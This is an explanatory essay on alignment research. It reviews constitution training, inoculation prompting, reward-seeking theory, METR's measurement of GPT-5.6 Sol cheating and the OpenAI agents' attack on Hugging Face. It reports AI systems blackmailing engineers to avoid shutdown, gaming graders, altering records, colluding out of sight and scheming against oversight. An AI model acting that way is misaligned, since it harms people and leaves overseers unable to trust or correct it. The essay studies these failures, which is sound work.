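Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* introduces an article that places Anthropic's constitution mostly among standards. A standard can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but someone has to decide what it requires.

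### Whether reasons help

The main evidence that reasons help comes from Anthropic. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues first tried to correct this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had an unethical way to reach its goal and didn't take it (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). This lowered its rate of misconduct in similar tests only from 22 to 15 percent.

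The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, which led the model to discuss its values and ethical obligations. They removed the instructions before training on the transcripts. The best version reduced misconduct to about 3 percent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent.

A set of only 3 million tokens did equally well, although it looked much less like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Claude had revised each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this revision, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

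Training on reasons may help because they provide evidence that actions alone do not. A system that respects privacy and one that expects to be caught might be equally likely to refuse to blackmail someone. An explanation about privacy is more likely to come from the system that respects it, so training on the explanation can help separate the two. But a system that wants to look good might write the same explanation. The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, since the extra instructions may have improved the answers in other ways.

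Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The researchers don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where the rewards encourage it. Later work on Anthropic's research blog described other failures by AI agents in simulated deployments, including altering records and hiding a code change.

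### When examples and documents disagree

Written principles could be especially useful when examples fit two goals equally well. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models that assigned trading crews to voyages in an invented world. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules loosely based on egalitarian principles, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example assignments in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

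The examples fit both aims, so the documents determined which aim each model usually followed when the two later conflicted. The model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, to favour profit over the charter. The other 8,028 still fitted both aims, so only the changed examples provided evidence about which to pursue. The charter model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking only about its principles would not have revealed the change.

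The documents were also a poor substitute for demonstrations. In another test, the researchers gave examples of five of the charter's clauses but left two for the models to learn from the documents alone. The documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. Both models followed the demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

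Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence further. After training on assignments where the two aims agreed, a model that answered without reasoning was only 8 percentage points more likely to follow the charter than a model without the documents. The difference had been 34 points with example answers. Models that reasoned first often considered the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway.

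These experiments used invented settings and mostly one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading developers have better methods. Still, the results suggest that written principles help most when later training leaves a question open, and may do little when even a small part of that training contradicts them.

### Reasons against bare rules

Khursheed and colleagues compared reasons with bare rules more directly. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. One constitution gave no reasons. Another stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The last derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour America. One reason given was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

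The researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on each constitution, using documents, examples of reasoning, and rewards from a judge model. They then rewarded these models, and the original without constitution training, for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 percent to 82 percent after 60 updates. The constitution-trained models reached 60 percent by then, and after 120 updates they were about as harmful as the original. The reasons behind the rules made little difference.

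The models still mentioned the rules in their reasoning. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the models with constitutions argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model after the same training. In one case, a model argued that a shiv is "just a small weapon". After training on a constitution had taught the models to consider their rules, the later rewards taught them to explain those rules away.

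This was a weak test of whether good reasons help. It used one fairly small model, trained once on each constitution, and loyalty to a country is an odd reason to avoid harm. Khursheed and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), which found that models were less likely to reinterpret rules when the values behind those rules were explained. Giving reasons therefore has some advantage over giving only examples, and perhaps over giving only rules, but there is little evidence that it keeps models following the rules when they are rewarded for breaking them.

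### The same behaviour with a different description

In the methods above, developers try to make a model behave as a text describes. They can also leave faulty training answers or rewards unchanged and edit the training prompt to ask for the unwanted behaviour. When the model is in use, they remove the request and hope that the behaviour disappears with it. Two groups published this idea in October 2025 and called it inoculation prompting.

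In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, though often still in capitals. When the training answers were the same but the prompts asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

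The gradient suggests why this works. Suppose the next token is a Spanish word to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 percent. The derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999. If the prompt asks for Spanish, the probability might be 98 percent, and the derivative is only 0.98 − 1 = −0.02. Training on the same token then pushes its score upward about 50 times less. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that making a trait less surprising reduces the pressure on the model to adopt it generally.

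The meaning of the prompt seems to matter, not just its presence. In one experiment, the researchers taught a model a made-up association between a named character and a trait. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation after the model had learned it, but not before.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to four faults. One was writing programs that pass a visible test but fail on other inputs. The training solutions all did this, and the prompts asked for it. When prompts after training didn't ask for it, the model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four prompts the researchers tried, it did better than before training, perhaps because the faulty solutions still taught it to write valid code.

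The other faults were a false association in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and abusive language. Results depended on the prompt's wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against agreement with wrong answers than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." Prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually protected better against it afterwards. But developers must know about a fault in advance to describe it, and the method made two of the six models tested more willing to misbehave on request.

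Neither group tested reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). As Jose and Stastny describe the result in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to reward hack in reinforcement learning could become broadly misaligned, much as models fine-tuned on insecure code did. Presenting reward hacking as acceptable during training blocked the broader misalignment.

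The effect of rewarding a hack can depend on the prompt. The reward strengthens cheating against instructions when the prompt calls for an honest solution, but strengthens behaviour the instructions allow when the prompt permits cheating. A network that already distinguishes permitted from forbidden behaviour can generalise differently from the two cases, even if it learns to hack in both.

Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could provide the same protection. They added synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable to a model's training text, then rewarded the model for hacking without changing the prompts. The model described hacking favourably but still became broadly misaligned after learning to hack. Putting the permission in the training prompt prevented the misalignment in the same setting. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can establish new associations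 but do not easily override old ones, such as the one between cheating and being bad.

### What inoculation leaves behind

The unwanted behaviour may return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains inoculation as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the normal range of prompts. If this explanation is right, the method protects users only when their prompts do not resemble those triggers.

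Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the triggers can be surprisingly broad. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model seemed well-behaved without a system prompt but often gave malicious answers when the prompt was "You are a direct, honest assistant".

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 percent of tests that used the same answer format. When it was trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so in nine of ten training runs when the test had no system prompt. When the researchers used the inoculation prompt in the test too, it did so almost every time. Even testing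 with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the behaviour back, though runs varied widely.

Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the experiment in which an educational framing had seemed to make insecure code harmless. GPT-4.1 trained on this data behaved well in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. The same prompt had little effect on GPT-4o.

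Inoculation may leave less misalignment in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by itself or by another model. With the exact inoculation prompt in place, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6 percent after training on the other model's. After training on its own answers, it showed no misalignment under a harmless variation of the prompt. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. MacDiarmid and colleagues likewise found that training a model on human preferences after it had learned to reward hack left it misaligned only in some contexts.

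### Why selection has no counterpart

In reinforcement learning, each update depends on how probable the model's answer was given its prompt. A developer can therefore change what the network learns by changing the prompt, even if the answer and its reward stay the same. Natural selection depends only on reproduction, so how people describe a behavior makes no difference. If deceiving a rival leads to two extra children, the genes behind the deception spread equally whether people call it theft or a permitted move in a game.

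An animal's circumstances provide some context, and selection can favour behaviour that depends on it, such as treating relatives better than strangers. But the animal must be able to detect the relevant cue, and responding to it must affect reproduction, usually over many generations. A pretrained network can already read a sentence nobody has used before, so developers can add a new context without waiting for the network to develop a response to it.

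Learning within a lifetime is a closer analogy than natural selection. A child who wins a card game by bluffing can learn that bluffing is allowed in card games without learning to lie to friends, especially if someone has explained the rules. Instructions therefore give developers some of the influence that parents have and natural selection lacks. But a child may also learn to excuse lying by calling it a game.

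### Who judges compliance

The case for written intentions is strongest when a reward or a set of examples leaves the goal unclear, because words then bring the learned goal closer to the intended one. When the examples fitted two aims, Baines and colleagues' documents determined which one a model adopted. Inoculation prompts can also limit what a model learns from faulty answers.

A sceptic can reply that putting intentions into words moves the proxy problem to whoever interprets them. Suppose two graders read "Do not help anyone cause serious harm" and disagree about 5 of 100 requests. Two models, each trained on one grader's judgments, could learn different rules from the same sentence. Clearer wording might reduce the disagreement, but training would still follow each grader's interpretation.

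Using a model as the judge doesn't remove this difficulty. When Kutasov and colleagues used their human-preference grader to select training transcripts, they got worse results than when they used a model that checked whether the assistant had resisted temptation. They think the preference grader had the same poor sense of appropriate conduct as the model they were trying to correct.

Even a suitable judge may be used in the wrong situations. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. The original gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate on one set of test problems rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the models with constitutions also learned to hack. The researchers then mixed in conversations in which a judge rewarded following the constitution, including its rule against gaming evaluations, but this did not reduce hacking in code. The models with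 constitutions still cheated about half as often as the original on text tasks unlike the coding tasks, so their earlier training had some lasting effect.

After training, the model has to interpret the words itself. Khursheed and colleagues cite two incidents from 2026. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. A clearer definition of "simulated" might have helped Claude, but the OpenAI agents had apparently understood the limit they broke.

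The sceptical reading seems right wherever rewards and written rules conflict, at least in the experiments so far. Writing down an intention doesn't guarantee that the reward will match it, but it gives people something to check the reward against. OpenAI has released tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. These can reveal some failures that ordinary rewards miss, but their value depends on how well they and their graders capture what OpenAI meant.

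## Systems that know how they are scored

A network trained on enough text to understand a written rule has also been trained on text about the tests, graders and rewards that developers use to enforce such rules. It could therefore learn to pursue a high score directly. Natural selection could hardly have made our ancestors pursue inclusive fitness directly, because they had no concept of it.

Aiming at the score would narrow the inner gap but leave the outer gap unchanged, as with the pleasing assistant in the thumbs-up example. If the developers replaced the button with a different grader, an assistant that aimed at the score would adapt to the new grader, including its mistakes.

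### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025. Mallen restated it the following month in Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers*. The model describes a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that push it towards certain actions. Mallen and Shlegeris use it to identify which patterns lead to actions in training that give those patterns influence over the released system.

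For an agent that repairs programs, the chain of causes and effects looks roughly like this:

the agent's code → tests pass → reward → influence on the released system → long-term power → whatever the power is for

Suppose that one of the tests is mistaken and demands a wrong output.

1. A pattern in the network leads the agent to write code that prints this output.
2. Every test passes, and the grader gives a reward.
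3. Gradient descent strengthens the pattern.
4. Over many tasks, patterns that lead to more reward gain influence at the expense of the others.
5. The developers release the system, and the surviving patterns determine what it does.

The developers would have wanted the agent to report the mistaken test. But if it had, it would have lost the reward, so training would have weakened any pattern that led it to report the mistake. The patterns that remain can lead the agent to pursue quite different points in the chain.

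| Motive | What it aims at | Why it satisfies the mistaken test | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or influence on the released system | The grader will accept the answer | Look for whatever would score well |
| Scheming | Something that long-term power would help to achieve | A high score leads to release, and release may lead to power | Weaken human oversight when it can get away with it |
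| A mixture of narrower motives, which Mallen calls a "kludge" | Earlier steps, such as making a stubborn test pass | That usually worked before | Repeat its habits, including where they no longer make sense |

All three agents write the same code and get the same reward, so the reward can't favour one over another. As with the tied goals discussed earlier, the outcome depends on which motive is easier for training to build.

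Mallen thinks fitness-seeking has an advantage over a mixture because its single goal applies to every task, so training on any task strengthens it. Scheming shares this advantage but requires the extra thought that high scores are useful only as long as they serve a further aim. If that thought never changes what the agent does in training, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

On the other side, Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while few other goals would lead to good performance in training. Suppose there are 1,000 goals that could motivate scheming for every other goal that performs as well. If scheming also needs ten extra bits of reasoning, and each bit halves the chance that training finds it, the two considerations roughly cancel. Nobody knows the real numbers. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25 percent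 that ordinary methods would produce a schemer if developers used them to train a goal-directed system that was somewhat better than human and understood its own training.

Mallen notes that inoculation prompting can help the intended goal compete. An obedient agent told to "Make every test pass, even if a test is wrong" will also print the wrong output that a faulty test expects.

Mallen has since said that the model leaves out some important influences. The largest may be reflection, since a system that thinks about its own motives could change them. The model also omits many of the specific ways a motive can arise in training, as well as the influence of culture. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection on our ancestors' behaviour, and Mallen expects something similar in AI systems once they can remember, communicate and keep learning over long periods. He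 still considers the model useful for short- to medium-term predictions.

### Kinds of fitness-seeker

Mallen's essay distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker, which he calls idealised cases with blurry boundaries. The familiar kind is the *reward-on-the-episode seeker*, which aims for a high reward on the current episode. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, which need not be a single conversation. If a grader separately scores a model's review of its own work, the work and the review are two episodes, and a reward-seeker doing the review has no reason to protect the work's score.

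A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about what strengthens its current action. In basic reinforcement learning, this is the return, or the sum of the rewards that follow the action:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ discounts later rewards. When a language model gets a single reward at the end of a task, every action has the same return (ignoring the discount), so the action seeker behaves exactly like an episode seeker. They behave differently if developers also approve or disapprove of individual actions. Suppose an action earns 2 points but reduces what later actions earn by 5, and training strengthens each action only by its own points. Only the action seeker would take that action. An agent this short-sighted might be less dangerous, because no single action could achieve very much.

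A *deployment influence seeker* wants to be the system that does the work after release, whether or not this requires a high reward. In what Mallen calls an honest test, developers offer a system real control over its own training in an isolated environment and watch what it does. A reward-seeker that believed them would set its reward to the maximum, while an influence seeker would decline because it would expect the developers to withdraw a system that accepted.

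This depends on the system believing the developers, which is a lot to assume, since it could reasonably suspect that they would stop it and train against what it had just done. But Mallen thinks developers would probably notice reward-seekers somehow before they became dangerous. Reward-seekers might even make decent monitors, because one watching another copy of itself would gain nothing by hiding the copy's misconduct, at least while developers could recognise the misconduct and reward the report.

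If developers find signs of bad motives and keep training until the signs disappear, they may be left with an influence seeker, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that no longer trusts their offers. If they stop earlier, they must either release a system they know has bad motives or let competitors get ahead. Natural selection on our ancestors had no stage in which somebody looked for bad motives and so favoured motives that were harder to see.

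### When reward-seeking spreads

The behavioral selection model doesn't predict which motive will win. *Physics of RL* takes up part of this question with a mathematical toy model. It divides a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. If *p* is the share of reward-seeking attempts, *a* is their average reward and *b* is the average reward of the others, then

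expected reward = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The model allows *p*, *a* and *b* to change between 0 and 1, each according to an underlying number, its log-odds. Following the gradient of the expected reward changes these log-odds at the following rates, apart from a constant for how quickly each can be learned:

for *p*: *p*(1 − *p*) × (*a* − *b*)

for *a*: *p* × *a*(1 − *a*)

for *b*: (1 − *p*) × *b*(1 − *b*)

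Reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more than the alternative. Each approach also improves in proportion to how often the system uses it.

Suppose a system seeks reward in 1 percent of its attempts at one kind of task, and that these attempts earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.3. The share of reward-seeking attempts, *p*, grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.003, and the average reward of ordinary attempts, *b*, grows at a rate of 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.21. Ordinary skill therefore improves about 70 times as fast as reward-seeking spreads. By the time ordinary attempts also earn 0.6, reward-seeking has hardly spread and has lost most of its advantage.

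If the system trains on 100 kinds of task, and thinking about the grader on one task makes it more likely to do so on all the others by the same amount, while skill at one task doesn't help with the rest, then the push towards reward-seeking is 100 × 0.003 = 0.3, which exceeds 0.21. If the system had started with reward-seeking in only 0.1 percent of attempts, it would take about 1,000 kinds of task to produce the same push.

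The main prediction is that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and that the lower the starting rate of reward-seeking, the more variety is needed before it takes over. The boundary between reward-seeking taking over and not taking over is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The pattern also held in simulations with differing tasks, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills did.

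This is a problem for developers because varied training also helps correct narrow proxies. Moving the coin in CoinRun taught agents to stop relying on its position. With enough different tasks, every local shortcut fails on some of them, but every task still has a grader, so trying to satisfy the grader can work on all of them.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the prediction. *Physics of RL* itself calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that attempts divide cleanly into two types and that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. One reader objected that the model ignores how much training it takes to learn a skill. If reward-seeking requires all the same task-specific skills plus extra reasoning, training might not favor the extra reasoning. Another reader argued that transfer between tasks can't define reward-seeking,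 since arithmetic transfers too. Varied training might therefore strengthen general problem-solving as much as it strengthens thinking about the grader. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the dynamics in small language models where researchers can control the starting rates and skills.

In a second toy model, the outcome also depends on where training begins. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a process in which strategies that a system tries early gain a growing advantage, and in which the reward does not determine the reasoning behind a strategy. If real training works this way, pretraining and example answers could affect the result by making reward-seeking rare at the start.

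### Counting cheats in GPT-5.6 Sol

Models now exploit their graders often enough to interfere with measuring their abilities. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). The tests comprise more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

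METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one case, the model obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
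|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure. The spread is still informative, because a grader that missed the cheating would have rated the model as far more capable, and training on those outcome scores would have reinforced the cheating along with everything else.

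The result is weaker evidence about why models cheat. METR notes that prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often they do. A model may also cheat because it has learned particular tricks, without pursuing high scores in general. OpenAI had to approve the post, which raises a question about its independence, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would have noticed something worse. It would worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they might have learned to hide it. Mallen sees the same danger in training against visible reward-seeking.

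### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks, and many of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

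Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30 to 40 percent of its targets. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

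Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer, ahead of stealing answers. A simple habit of grabbing the answer does not easily explain this, because the agents already had the answer. A false belief about the grader was guiding a project that lasted for days. At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in altering the records of their own work. Where they explained this in their reasoning, they always aimed to deceive the automated scorer, never people.

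Other findings don't fit a simple desire for reward. Agents often took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent seeking only reward on its own episode would not do. Some thought the scorer would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose, and other agents used this argument to recruit them. Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help fellow agents. A researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of this inclination. The agents knew the attack was unethical but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group.

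The investigators' account of the agents' goals is provisional, because they had six days on site, could not question the internal model, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about. Other copies of it had also taken part in the attack.

### Why the incidents don't identify a cause

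Neither case shows that the models learned to pursue scores because they were rewarded for passing tests, though that may be true. METR tested a finished model, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the internal model.

Several kinds of training could have contributed. Graders may have rewarded cheating on earlier coding tasks. Rewards for completing long tasks may have trained the models to persist when they should have given up, and rewards for teamwork may have made them too willing to follow other agents. Pretraining included a lot of text about tests and how to beat them. The situation also mattered, because an agent given an impossible task can only fail or cheat. To separate these causes, investigators would have to compare the model before and after each training stage, or repeat the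 training with one part removed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misconduct resulted from specific reinforcement learning runs.

OpenAI has published something closer to this for an older model, o3. In a March 2026 post written with Apollo Research, it examined versions of o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training continued, the model reasoned more about how someone might grade or monitor it. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which it said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because on one test such thoughts became more common while the length stayed about the same.

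Successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this stage, so rewarded cheating is probably not the main explanation either. Thinking about the grader may instead have helped the model do well on legitimate tasks, as in the toy model. Even here, the researchers identified only the stage of training, not the particular rewards responsible.

### Habits or a desire for reward

The opposing view, which is close to Turner's, is that reward builds habits tied to particular situations without creating a desire for reward. *Physics of RL* grants that a system could in principle get perfect scores by memorising a good action for every training task, without any concept of reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. This is reward hacking, but the model may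 do it without any reasoning about how its work will be graded. On this view, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a large collection of such habits.

A model's written reasoning can't show conclusively why it acted, since it may act on beliefs it never mentions. After further training, the share of o3's attempts at one test that included written reasoning about grading fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and its misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI and Apollo could not tell whether the model's reasons had improved or it had stopped writing them down.

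A better test is to change what the model believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker should change its behaviour to match, and a model with fixed habits should carry on as before. But a model that learns that graders reward a certain style of code might adopt the style because it assumes that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against somebody else. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward style *f* and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then

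grader gap = (rate of *f* in the first copy) − (rate of *f* in the second copy)

If the first copy uses the style in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and the leadership would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

In the saved versions of o3, the gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. The gaps stayed small when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another, with no grader involved. The researchers also tested honesty with a task the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. What the model believed the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept the promise in the late version than in the early one. *A toy environment for exploring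 reasoning about reward* describes a similar trend, in which further training made a model favour hints about reward over direct instructions.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack, which raised its gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), points out that any reliable way of changing a model's beliefs could replace the invented documents.

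Unlike cheating alone, these results count against the habit view for o3, because a fixed trick wouldn't reverse when the grader's supposed preference did. But they come from one training run and from versions that had not had safety training. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that needs it to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. A defender of the habit view could say that o3 had learned one very broad habit of finding out how someone will judge an answer and then satisfying the judge. That may be right, but a broader habit is less reassuring, since a model with this one would follow a mistaken grader against the wishes of its users and developers.

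## Inspecting and correcting a network before release

Natural selection acted on motives only through their effects on reproduction. Developers also judge a system mainly by its results, but they can inspect the network that produced those results and change or discard it before anyone relies on it.

### What developers can read

A network's parameters stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, usually thousands per token at every layer. Together, the parameters and activations include every belief the model acts on, but a person could study them for years without learning whether the model is honest. The model's written reasoning is much easier to read, but it can omit some of those beliefs.

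In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes distinguishes access to a network's internals from understanding them, using the example of a model that reliably answers "apple" to some prompt. The model's developers can view every number involved and run gradient descent on the parameters, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. But they might need decades to explain satisfactorily why the answer was "apple" and not "banana". Aeroplane designers, by contrast, could probably explain fairly quickly why their plane tended to pitch left in thin air.

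### The white-box argument

Byrnes was replying to *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay in which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. They call AI systems "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". The relevant part of their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Parents and teachers can shape a child's brain only from outside, through example, reward and punishment, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told.
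2. Anyone who could observe and modify everything in a brain could calculate which changes to its connections would produce a desired change in behaviour.
3. Developers can do this with a network, using gradient descent.
4. If a network were secretly planning to kill people, the plan would take up circuitry. Gradient descent would rebuild that circuitry into something that improved performance.
5. Developers can also repeat an experiment many times and reset the system's memory each time, so the system can't adapt to them.

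Correcting a network by gradient descent doesn't require anyone to understand it. In the discussion below Byrnes's essay, Belrose explains that the claim is about optimisers that update a system's circuitry directly, and she thinks it holds for a very wide range of future systems, not just language models. Some critics missed the point about optimisers and objected that research into how networks work is slow. The slow pace is a fair reason to doubt that developers will understand a network, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will fail to correct one.

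The fourth step is the weakest. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, imagines an agent that has a goal unrelated to humanity and understands that it needs a high score in training. Gradient descent would make this agent better at scoring without changing its goal. Belrose and Pope may be right that gradient descent would remove a plan that contributes nothing during training, since the network could put that circuitry to better use. But the motive behind the plan may make the agent work hard at every task, in which case removing the motive would lower the score.

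Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without their brain overwriting it. He guesses this is because brains edit desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent, so the example is weak evidence that a language model could do the same. Samin adds that evolution also had "white-box" access to the brain's architecture. That is a loose use of the term, because natural selection never calculated what a change to a brain would do.

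White-box optimisation gives developers precise control over whatever they can score. To find a motive that doesn't affect any score, they need some understanding of how the network works. Pessimists worry that engineers may learn from this understanding how to make networks more capable before they learn how to make them safe. They also doubt that a theory tested on weaker systems will hold for the first system that could escape human control. These are reasonable worries about relying on a complete theory, but auditors can already learn something from partial findings.

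### Finding a concept in the activations

Researchers can find a concept in a network by comparing activations when the concept is present with activations when it is absent. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes a typical procedure for personality traits.

1. Researchers write 200 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair shows a high level of the trait and the other a low level. The two match in length, topic and grammar, so that the trait is the main difference.
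2. They run every sentence through the network and record the activations at the last token.
3. Within each pair, they subtract the low sentence's activations from the high sentence's.
4. They average the 200 differences and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction for the trait.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (4, 5) for flattering sentences and (1, 1) for frank ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To measure a new answer, researchers multiply its activations by these numbers and add the results. An answer with activations (2, 4) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. The average flattering sentence scores 6.4 and the average frank one 1.4, so this answer is 60 percent of the way from frank to flattering. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) compares this measure, called a projection, with the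 choices models make in economic games, such as how much money they share.

The score might only accompany flattery without causing it. Researchers test this by steering:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the activations, *v* is the direction, and λ sets the strength and sign of the change. With λ = −3, the answer above moves to (0.2, 1.6) and scores 1.4, like an average frank sentence. If the model's answers then become franker, the direction has some control over flattery. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes another use of steering, in which researchers add a direction from a misaligned model to an aligned one without changing any parameters.

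A sparse autoencoder, like the one used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, doesn't need paired sentences. It produces many candidate features, and researchers then have to work out what each one represents.

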